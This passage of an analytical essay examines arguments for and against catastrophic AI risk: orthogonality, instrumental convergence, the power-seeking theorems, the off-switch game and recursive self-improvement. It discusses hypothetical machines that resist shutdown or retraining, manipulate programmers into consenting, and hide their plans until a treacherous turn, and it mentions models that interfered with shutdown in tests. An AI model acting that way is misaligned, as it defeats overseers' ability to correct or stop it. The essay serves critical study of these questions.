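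Loosemore also thinks these scenarios seem plausible only because people imagine one type of machine, which he calls the Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements whose parts have clear meanings. It breaks each goal into smaller ones and chooses whatever gives the highest expected score. His alternative is a "swarm relaxation intelligence", made of many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, which keep adjusting to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Its motives arise in the same way, so a lot of context influences every decision and a single badly written goal is less likely to determine what it does. Loosemore knows of no working general intelligence of the logical type, but he counts all humans, about seven billion, as the swarm type.

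Later developments support his attack on the logical picture. Today's language models are neural networks, and nobody writes their goals as explicit statements. But his seven billion examples include plenty of people who understood exactly what others wanted and harmed them anyway, so a mind that balances many constraints can still have bad motives if the constraints are wrong.

His most optimistic claim is that even a badly designed logical machine would repair itself. It would notice the contradiction, turn itself into a swarm intelligence and give a secure place to "checking code", which compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. In the longer version, it does this to avoid becoming unstable, not out of respect for human values. But if it already accepts that it is fallible, it has no contradiction to remove. It would have a reason to add checks on its predictions,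 because false predictions lead to worse plans, but also a reason to leave out any check that blocked its highest-scoring plan.

### Telling the machine to do what people mean

Designers could include such a check from the start by telling the machine to do what they mean. Alexander argues that a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer the way its programmer wants could manipulate the programmer into wanting a nuclear war, because that would be quicker than developing a drug. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a machine that maximises its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains.

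His story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that grants wishes by resetting time until it gets a suitable outcome. The device has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids any future in which someone presses that button. A burning beam falls on the user just as they reach for the button.

Loosemore has a good answer to the rewiring story. He asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking permission. He says Yudkowsky has quietly assumed that efficiency outranks every other instruction, when designers could easily rank it lower. In these stories, the machine tries to maximise approval or avoid regret. A requirement to get permission first is different from these goals because it also applies to the rewiring.

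The question of what counts as permission remains. The machine could describe its plan in terms that the programmers misunderstand, or talk them into it without any surgery. If its underlying goal still favours the missiles, it has a reason to look for such loopholes. A machine that aimed to do what people meant would have no such reason, since consent based on a misunderstanding would not be what they meant.

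Alexander is less dismissive of a more careful version, in which the machine follows what people want now, with their brains unaltered. He answers "Maybe" when asked whether this would work. He worries that the approach has some subtle flaw and that nobody knows how to put it into mathematics. He also worries that it might work, because a machine that did exactly what the head of Google wanted would take over the world if told to.

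Bensinger objected that programmers have to write the goal of an early, limited version of the machine, which he calls the seed, and that the seed may not understand instructions like "do what I mean" or "be friendly". They can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist yet. They could tell the seed to become friendly once it is clever enough, but they would have to describe friendliness in terms it could already use. If the description were slightly wrong, the seed would develop in the wrong direction, and by the time it understood what they had meant, it would have no reason to care.

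### Whether intelligence brings values with it

Mitchell's version of the objection is deeper, because it denies that designers could separate a machine's intelligence from its values. She was responding to Russell's climate controller, which has no common sense, even though Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which she quotes, includes "general wisdom and social skills". She argues that in people, intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self. A generally intelligent machine would likewise develop its objectives by being part of human society and culture, and engineers could not simply insert them. As it pursued those objectives, the common sense, values and social judgement "without which general intelligence cannot exist" would restrain it.

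Mitchell supports this with an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A brain's hardware calculates very fast, but people can't use that speed to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell infers that a thinking machine might not combine human flexibility with a computer's speed and precision. She admits that she can't prove general intelligence is inseparable from human limitations.

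Mitchell is surely right that general intelligence requires common sense, if that means knowing how the world works and what people will do. A machine without it would not get into the nuclear base. Social judgement is more ambiguous, since it could mean either the ability to predict what people will find acceptable or the inclination to do it. A confidence trickster has the ability without the inclination. Mitchell needs to show that general intelligence requires the inclination too, and the trickster suggests that it doesn't, even in humans.

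A sceptic also can't consistently use both Mitchell's argument and Pinker's, because Pinker thinks a system's goals come from outside its intelligence. If he is right, an intelligent machine need not want power, but it need not want what people want either.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a biological argument for a view close to Mitchell's. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. For this reason, the paper calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. But an intelligent creature's values need not be benevolent. A cat, for example, uses its intelligence to meet its own needs, including by killing mice. If training gives machines values, as evolution gave them to animals, those values will depend on what the training rewards.

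### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply to Mitchell is the orthogonality thesis, a term Bostrom (2012) introduced in *The Superintelligent Will*. He describes intelligence and final goals as independent axes along which possible agents can vary, so that in principle "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

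A lot depends on this definition of intelligence. Bostrom illustrates it with a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, but says the man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being who understood them, a machine could lack whatever faculty that takes and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

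The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, which would support the thesis. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he argues, a strong enough desire could override them, or a machine could become highly intelligent without acquiring them.

Given this definition, the charge of contradiction would succeed only if planning well required human values, and none of the sceptics has shown that it does. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence some arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. *General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower thesis, closer to engineering, that if people can build human-level machines at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds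 for any superintelligence they could build. Even this leaves open which of these machines people are likely to build.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for AI risk slides from the possibility of hostile machines to their likelihood. Bostrom's 2012 paper does make a claim about likelihood, which is that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That was reasonable at the time, when a programmer could write a counting goal in a few lines and nobody could write down human values. It is less convincing now that developers train AI on huge quantities of human writing. Making such a system pursue one simple goal and disregard everything else it has learned might be harder than giving it a rough version of ordinary human concerns.

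### Two senses of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduce the standard argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. They accept that each premise may be true but deny that the two together support the conclusion. They say that the claim about control requires general intelligence, whereas orthogonality requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

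The cure scenario requires a machine that thinks broadly enough to defeat humanity but never broadly enough to question its order. A general intelligence can look beyond its immediate task, so it might ask whether its goal is worth pursuing and drop the plan to kill everyone. If a machine can't do this, it might be too narrow to escape human control.

A defender can answer by using the instrumental sense throughout. To carry out the missile plan, the machine has to understand computer security, military procedures and the people who follow them. All of this is prediction and planning, and the machine never has to judge whether curing cancer is worthwhile. Instrumental reasoning could be enough to escape human control if it works in every domain, unlike a chess program's, which works in only one.

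Even a machine that questioned its goal would need a standard to judge it by. People who give up an ambition usually do so because of something else they care about, such as their family or health. A machine that cared only about the number of cancer cases would judge its goal by that number, so reflection alone would give it no reason to change the goal.

Müller and Cannon's objection therefore doesn't show that the scenario is contradictory, but it is stronger against some designs than others. If engineers write a goal in one place and build a planner in another, the planner could improve while the goal stayed the same. A system that learns its skills and its aims from the same human writing has no such division, so when it reflects, it may find that the patients' lives matter to it as well.

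### Language models that understand the order

Most of this dispute took place before any machine could reliably follow ordinary instructions. Language models now do so routinely, and they can explain why a nuclear war would be a terrible cure for cancer. A far more capable successor would be unlikely to understand less. The version of the story in which the machine misunderstands its order is therefore no longer credible for these systems.

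Language models also weaken Bensinger's argument about timing, which assumed that a machine would have to receive its goal before it could understand what people meant. These models understand a great deal while they are still far too weak to defeat humanity, so developers can use that understanding when they train them further. People who rate a model's answers usually reward it for doing what the user evidently wanted. Companies are therefore trying to build something closer to the machine that aims at what its makers meant than to the one that only counts cases.

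*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to argue that language models have a high degree of moral understanding and are therefore much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. It applies the same reasoning to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but goes wrong in new situations. A standard example is a simple game-playing program that should use keys to open chests but learns to collect keys for their own sake. Any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. The paper argues that no known case comes close to the kind of failure that a catastrophe would require.

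The comparison with simple programs is fair, since a program trained only in a maze has learned nothing about what chests are for. The words "as a result" are harder to justify. Explaining why something is wrong takes knowledge, but the contraception analogy and the confidence trickster both show that knowledge need not govern conduct. A language model also learns from the writings of liars and murderers, and it can write a convincing speech for either. Its understanding makes good behaviour possible, but it needs further training before it will usually behave well.

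That training might work as intended, so that the model acts on what it knows people want. It might also work only in situations similar to those in training. Or the model might learn to use its knowledge of people to give answers they will approve of, even when it knows those answers are false. In all three cases, the model would give the same excellent explanation of why nobody should cure cancer with missiles. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* concedes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. To tell these cases apart, developers have to look at what a model does when the action that earns the reward is not the one people wanted.

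## Whether the machine would resist being stopped

The third premise is that a machine with a terrible goal would resist being switched off or given a better one. If people could easily do either, the machine would be much less frightening. Russell says that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common response to the danger among AI researchers. He answers that a superintelligence would already have thought of the switch, and that relying on it would be like trying to beat AlphaGo, a champion-level Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". His answer matters only if the machine has a reason to protect itself, and several well-known sceptics think it would have none.

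### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the standard argument for such a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will try to prevent that. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands the logic.

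The same argument applies to the cancer machine. Suppose it is developing a medicine and expects to remove 25 million cases if it stays on, but estimates a 10% chance that people will switch it off first and nobody will finish the work. That risk lowers the expected number of cases removed by 2.5 million. The machine chooses whatever removes the most cases, so it will disable the switch if doing so would lower the expected number by less than that.

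The assumption that nobody else would finish the work matters because a machine that aims at fewer cancer cases need not be the one that removes them. If people wanted to replace it with a faster machine that had the same goal, it should help them. But the designers might discover that it favours launching the missiles, which would remove all 50 million cases, and try to replace it with a machine that values the patients' lives and would develop the medicine. By the present machine's standard, that replacement would be worse, because 25 million cases would remain. It would therefore have a strong reason to resist the correction that would save everyone, though little reason to resist one that hardly affected its plans.

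Omohundro makes the same point about editing a machine's goal. He imagines a machine that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. A machine that could foresee this would protect its goal, since its future self would otherwise work against what it now values. He allows for a few odd exceptions. For example, a machine might add revenge to its goals and reveal this to its opponents to deter them.

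He derives other drives in the same way. More resources would help the robot play better chess, and copies of itself could play more games, so he expects it to steal resources and break into other computers. He says it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He doubts that barriers in the operating system would hold such a machine for long, because it would treat them as problems to solve.

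### What the argument needs

In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily do what would help it reach a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law.

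The step from "staying on would help" to "it will fight to stay on" depends on the machine having a lasting goal about the world. A robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee has a reason to stay on only until it delivers the cup. Keeping the number of cancer cases as low as possible has no such end point, because new cases would keep appearing for as long as there were people.

The machine also has to plan ahead. If it considers only the next hour, it has no reason to act today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow.

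Finally, the machine must have no stronger reason to defer to people. Disabling the switch was worth 2.5 million cases to the machine that was developing a medicine. If its designers had made it treat any interference with the switch as equivalent to 3 million cases of harm, it would leave the switch alone. The same penalty would not stop the machine that favoured the missiles from resisting replacement, because that machine would lose 25 million cases by giving way. The penalty therefore has to outweigh whatever the machine might gain by resisting, and designers may not know how much that is. A strict rule against interference would avoid having to choose a number, but it would need a good definition of interference.

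Omohundro's wording allows for such a safeguard. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, describes drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

### Instincts and subgoals

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the opposing case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helped our often violent ancestors gain status and reproduce, but it doesn't create the desire for status, any more than horns do. Natural selection gave even the simplest organisms a survival instinct. They argue that AI systems have no such instinct because they never went through natural selection, and so will serve whatever goals people set.

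LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species sometimes fight for access to females, and LeCun and Zador take this to suggest that the desire to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker's complaint about "alpha-male psychology" is similar.

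This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes intelligent and decides to rule the world, but not to Omohundro, who never claimed that intelligence brings an urge to survive. Russell replies that death isn't bad in itself for a machine, but that "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and this ability is enough for a machine to work out that it should stay on. Even the male elephants in their example fight because only the strongest can mate. Evolution linked the fighting to its benefit, and a machine could find such a link by planning.

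People who worry about AI sometimes invite confusion between a survival instinct and a subgoal of staying switched on. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a test in which a chatbot faced being shut down, and he concluded, "They want to survive like we do." According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), when a journalist asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered with the argument about subgoals. An animal with a survival instinct fights for its life whether or not this serves any further purpose, while a machine that stays on only to cure cancer should accept being switched off whenever that would lead to fewer cases of the disease. LeCun and Zador are right that this makes machines less stubborn than animals.

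In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the stronger objection that almost all stories of AI domination "smuggle in the assumption" that AI systems will be autonomous agents with unitary goals. He disputes that an AI system would have a lasting goal at all, so Russell's reply doesn't work against his objection. A system with no stable goal from one conversation to the next has nothing that staying on would help it achieve.

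### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the dispute more precise. They cite LeCun and Zador's article as an example of the view that such fears come from treating machines as people. They then prove, for a simplified kind of decision problem, that the tendency to keep options open does not require human-like instincts.

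Turner and colleagues model a machine that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its state. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects the greatest total reward. Since nobody knows what rewards a future machine will have, they ask which moves are optimal for most possible rewards.

For example, suppose a machine can either shut down and remain off forever, or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. Its reward depends only on which of these three outcomes it ends up in, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is better in the other four. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best in only 1% of the orders.

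The general theorem, as Thorstad restates it, compares two actions. Suppose that the futures open to the machine after the first action include a copy of those open to it after the second, once the states are relabelled, and that it can reach each set of futures only by taking the corresponding action. Then, however much the machine discounts later rewards, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. Being off forever is a single future, so shutting down is usually optimal for no more rearrangements than staying on.

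Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average reward a machine could obtain if it acted optimally. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. One that can choose freely between two states and stay there gets 2/3, because it takes the better of the two. But gaining power is not always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet for a randomly chosen goal the first action has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal.

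### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the conclusions people draw from it. The working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) announced five challenges to such theorems, and the 2026 paper develops three challenges to the theorem by Turner and colleagues.

Thorstad first argues that a machine could resist shutdown without causing a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal machines will tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense, but their theorem is about keeping options open. Thorstad argues that a machine could value its options without valuing them enough to disempower humanity. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. This is a serious problem for arguments that derive the whole catastrophe from instrumental convergence. It matters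 less for the cure scenario, where the machine already has a reason to kill everyone and the third premise only has to explain why people can't stop it.

Thorstad's second objection concerns how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the machine can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If ten Dreamland states replace the single shutdown state in the small example, the best outcome is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most machines would go to Dreamland. If they would, people have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because any sophisticated machine would see that the ten states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what machines will do.

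The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the cancer machine would let itself be stopped. Counting sheep doesn't remove any cancer, so every state in Dreamland would score as badly as being off. The machine resists because of its goal, and we can see this without counting rearrangements.

His last objection is that a machine acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. In the small example, a machine that assigns 3 to being off and less to A and B will shut itself down, although most rearrangements would keep it on. Getting such a machine need not be luck, because developers do not pick rewards at random. They may be trying to produce a machine that accepts shutdown, and how often they succeed depends on their methods, which the theorem does not cover. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the task of extending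 the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls an important kernel of truth in instrumental convergence, but finds that the idea has limited predictive value. In many situations no option gives the machine clearly more power than another, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict its choice. The options are easier to compare in the case of an off switch than in most cases, because a machine that stays off forever has hardly any power.

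### The off-switch game

The cancer machine resists because it treats its goal as settled. For the uncertain machines that Russell proposes, an attempt to switch them off would be evidence about what people want. He and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, analysed this in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell summarises the result by saying that a robot that is uncertain about a person's preferences has a "nonnegative incentive" to let the person switch it off, meaning that it never loses by doing so and may gain.

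The following version uses assumed numbers. A machine has a plan that might be worth +10 to a person or might be a disaster worth −100. It thinks the first has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. If it acts immediately, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. It can also explain the plan to the person, who knows which case is real and will switch the machine off if the plan is bad. The expected value is then

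0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The machine aims to do what is good for the person, who knows more about that than it does. It therefore does best by letting the person decide whether to stop it, and it doesn't need a separate rule about obedience.

A machine that is certain the plan is worth +10 gains nothing by asking an infallible person, because it expects 10 either way. If the person might reject a good plan by mistake, the machine expects less than 10 if it asks. The table adds a fallible person who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad.

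| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Let an infallible person decide | Let a person who errs 10% of the time decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −34 | 0 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

With these figures, the machine stops deferring to the fallible person once its confidence rises above about 98.9%. At 99%, it does slightly better by ignoring them. That might be reasonable if its confidence were justified, since people make mistakes. But a machine that was 99% sure for bad reasons would do the same, and that is when people would most need the switch.

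The cancer machine is an extreme version of the machine that is certain of its objective. If people tried to switch it off, it would learn that they disliked the plan, but their dislike wouldn't affect its score.

### Russell's proposal and its limits

The off-switch game is a simple case of what Russell calls an assistance game. In a basic assistance game, a person knows what they want and a robot does not, but the robot's job is to give it to them. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's choices, commands and requests. The person can also teach it deliberately.

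Russell acknowledges that the robot's uncertainty makes it defer only while it can still learn something. If no more evidence is available, it acts on the expected value. Suppose the machine in the example is 95% sure that its plan is good and nobody can tell it anything more. Acting has an expected value of 4.5, so it acts, despite a 5% chance of disaster.

Russell says the proof that such a robot will not make people worse off also depends on assumptions about its initial probabilities. If designers gave zero probability to people caring about staying conscious, no amount of protest could persuade the machine otherwise. The designers no longer have to list everything people value, but they still have to leave the machine able to discover it.

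The robot also has to interpret human behaviour, which is often irrational. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed people always act in their own interests might conclude that the player preferred to lose. People's preferences also change over time, and a machine could gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Actions often affect many people who want different things, so the machine needs to weigh their preferences. Solving all these problems would still leave enforcement, about which Russell is "less sanguine", because someone who wanted to take over the world could build a machine without the safeguard.

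### Does this help the sceptic?

The sceptic can fairly say that a machine would resist being stopped only if it had a lasting goal, could plan ahead and had nothing that outweighed the goal. Superintelligence alone wouldn't make it resist. The off-switch game describes a machine that could be extremely intelligent and would still let a human decide whether to switch it off. LeCun, Zador and Pinker are right on this point, and the third premise is too strong as a claim about every possible superintelligence.

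LeCun says machines will not preserve themselves unless people build that in. The worrier can reply that an ordinary goal such as curing cancer is enough to produce self-preservation by accident, so people have to design against it on purpose. Omohundro has seen no evidence that giving machines suitable goals is extremely hard, though he warns that simple proposals tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

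Deference at least requires designers to specify less than the whole of human values does. Designers who forget about the colour of the sky are unlikely to forget about the off switch, and a machine that accepts correction gives them a chance to repair their other omissions. This helps the sceptic, because a mistake under the first premise does not automatically lead to resistance under the third. But the sceptic's argument then depends heavily on deference, which is hard to test because a machine planning a treacherous turn would accept every shutdown until it was strong enough to resist.

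Current training methods could make a machine more or less likely to resist being stopped. Developers can reward a language model for accepting instructions to stop, without first writing down a theory of what people want. But they also reward agents for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, and if the reward depends only on finishing, a person who interrupts the task is one of those obstacles. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

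## Whether intelligence is enough to cure cancer or to kill everyone

A machine that has a terrible goal and resists being switched off still has to be strong enough to win. The fourth premise is that it becomes far more capable than people, and the fifth is that this capability is enough to kill everyone. The argument assumes that clever machines can build cleverer ones because AI research is mostly thinking, and that the cleverest can get what it wants because all it lacks is ideas. If these steps also require things that thinking can't supply, such as chips, experiments and physical labour, both premises are weaker.

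### The feedback argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for the fourth premise. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

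Whether he was right depends on how much each doubling of the machine's ability speeds up its research, and how much more work the next doubling takes. The next doubling may take more work because the machine has already made the easy improvements. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and so on. The total never reaches 24 months however many doublings there are, so in theory the machine's ability becomes infinite within two years. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes 12 months, which is exponential growth. If each takes three times as much work, each doubling takes longer than the last and the growth rate falls.

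| Effect of each doubling | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research twice as fast, next doubling takes the same work | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Research twice as fast, next doubling takes twice the work | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Research twice as fast, next doubling takes three times the work | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 91.1 |
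| Speed-up shrinks each time, next doubling takes 25% more work | 12 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 8.2 |

In the bottom row, the first doubling makes research twice as fast, the second makes it 1.5 times as fast again, the third 1.25 times, and so on. Progress speeds up, levels off and then slows down. After two doublings, an observer could easily mistake this for the explosion in the top row.

The table also shows that an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find. If each doubling made research twice as fast but the next doubling took half as much work again, the doublings would take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and would all be over within 48 months. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic has to show that the work needed eventually grows at least as fast as the machine's ability to do it.

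### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is what usually happens. He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Defenders of the hypothesis mostly imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

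Thorstad says that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth doesn't provide it, because rapid growth often stops. World population once grew so quickly that a famous 1960 model had it reaching infinity by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that research uses up the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a circuit every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, since it comes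 from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

The chip figure is less damaging than it looks. There were about 21 doublings in those 43 years, so each took only about 14% more effort than the one before. A feedback loop could keep up with that if each doubling made researchers 14% more productive.

Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

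But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the units. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially and says nobody has. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since measured the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, judged by how long they take a skilled person, and found that this length doubles every few months. That meets Thorstad's challenge, but a system that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as good at AI research.

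He also objects that if machines could do nine-tenths of a job instantly and the rest took as long as ever, the whole job would get only ten times faster. His other objection is that chip makers are running into limits set by heat, money and the size of atoms. These are good reasons to reject the idea of infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year.

Thorstad is most convincing on the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Bostrom's argument for infinite growth depends on progress becoming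 easier as machines improve. He based this on the steady doubling of computing power, which he assumed had taken roughly constant effort, but the effort had grown eighteenfold.

The fourth premise, that machines become far more capable than people, can be true without an intelligence explosion, because the change could be gradual. Thorstad accepts that some arguments for existential risk assume slower growth, but he thinks they face extra difficulties. Rivals and governments would have more time to react, the machine might never become powerful enough, and a distant threat gives people less reason to act now.

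### How much AI now speeds up AI research

It is harder to assume that the threat is distant than it was when Thorstad wrote. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on how much AI already contributes to its own development. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI models on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company also compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64% of the time.

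These figures come from companies with an interest in looking advanced, and some of them, such as the eightfold increase in lines of code, measure activity more than progress. In the companies' own tests, models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they usually fail at complex debugging.

Even so, some older sceptical forecasts now look weak, including the Stanford study's view that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Littman's airbag comparison no longer fits either. In two surveys from about a decade ago that Thorstad cites, the median AI researcher thought the chance of human-level AI would not reach 50% until around 2050 or later. The systems of 2026 are not human-level at everything, but anyone who still expects general AI to be many decades away has to explain why progress would stall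 now that AI does part of the research.

Growing use of AI in research does not by itself produce an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff, chips and data. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and trace a small improvement around the loop:

1. Suppose research effort rises by 1%. Their rough estimate is that AI algorithms eventually become about 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency both seem to have been tripling every year.
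2. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index score of the next model.
3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by another 1%. Each full point would therefore have to raise it by about 15%.

The best evidence on the third step comes from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of slightly less than 0.6%, then one of about 0.35%, and so on towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

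They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But the average could hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the value of each point is probably rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

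Progress can still be fast below the threshold, because companies are adding staff and chips very quickly. Total AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, even though transistors are hard to shrink any further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback, argues that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before anyone sees progress speed up.

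A shortage of chips could still slow the loop. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. If a more intelligent machine produces more ideas but has to wait for chips to test them, some of its extra intelligence is wasted.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. Machines may become extraordinarily good at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and making AI run more cheaply, while improving slowly at messier work. In that case the feedback loop would produce a machine that is superhuman at AI engineering, but the fifth premise requires one that is superhuman at dealing with laboratories, armies and people.

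### AI as a normal technology

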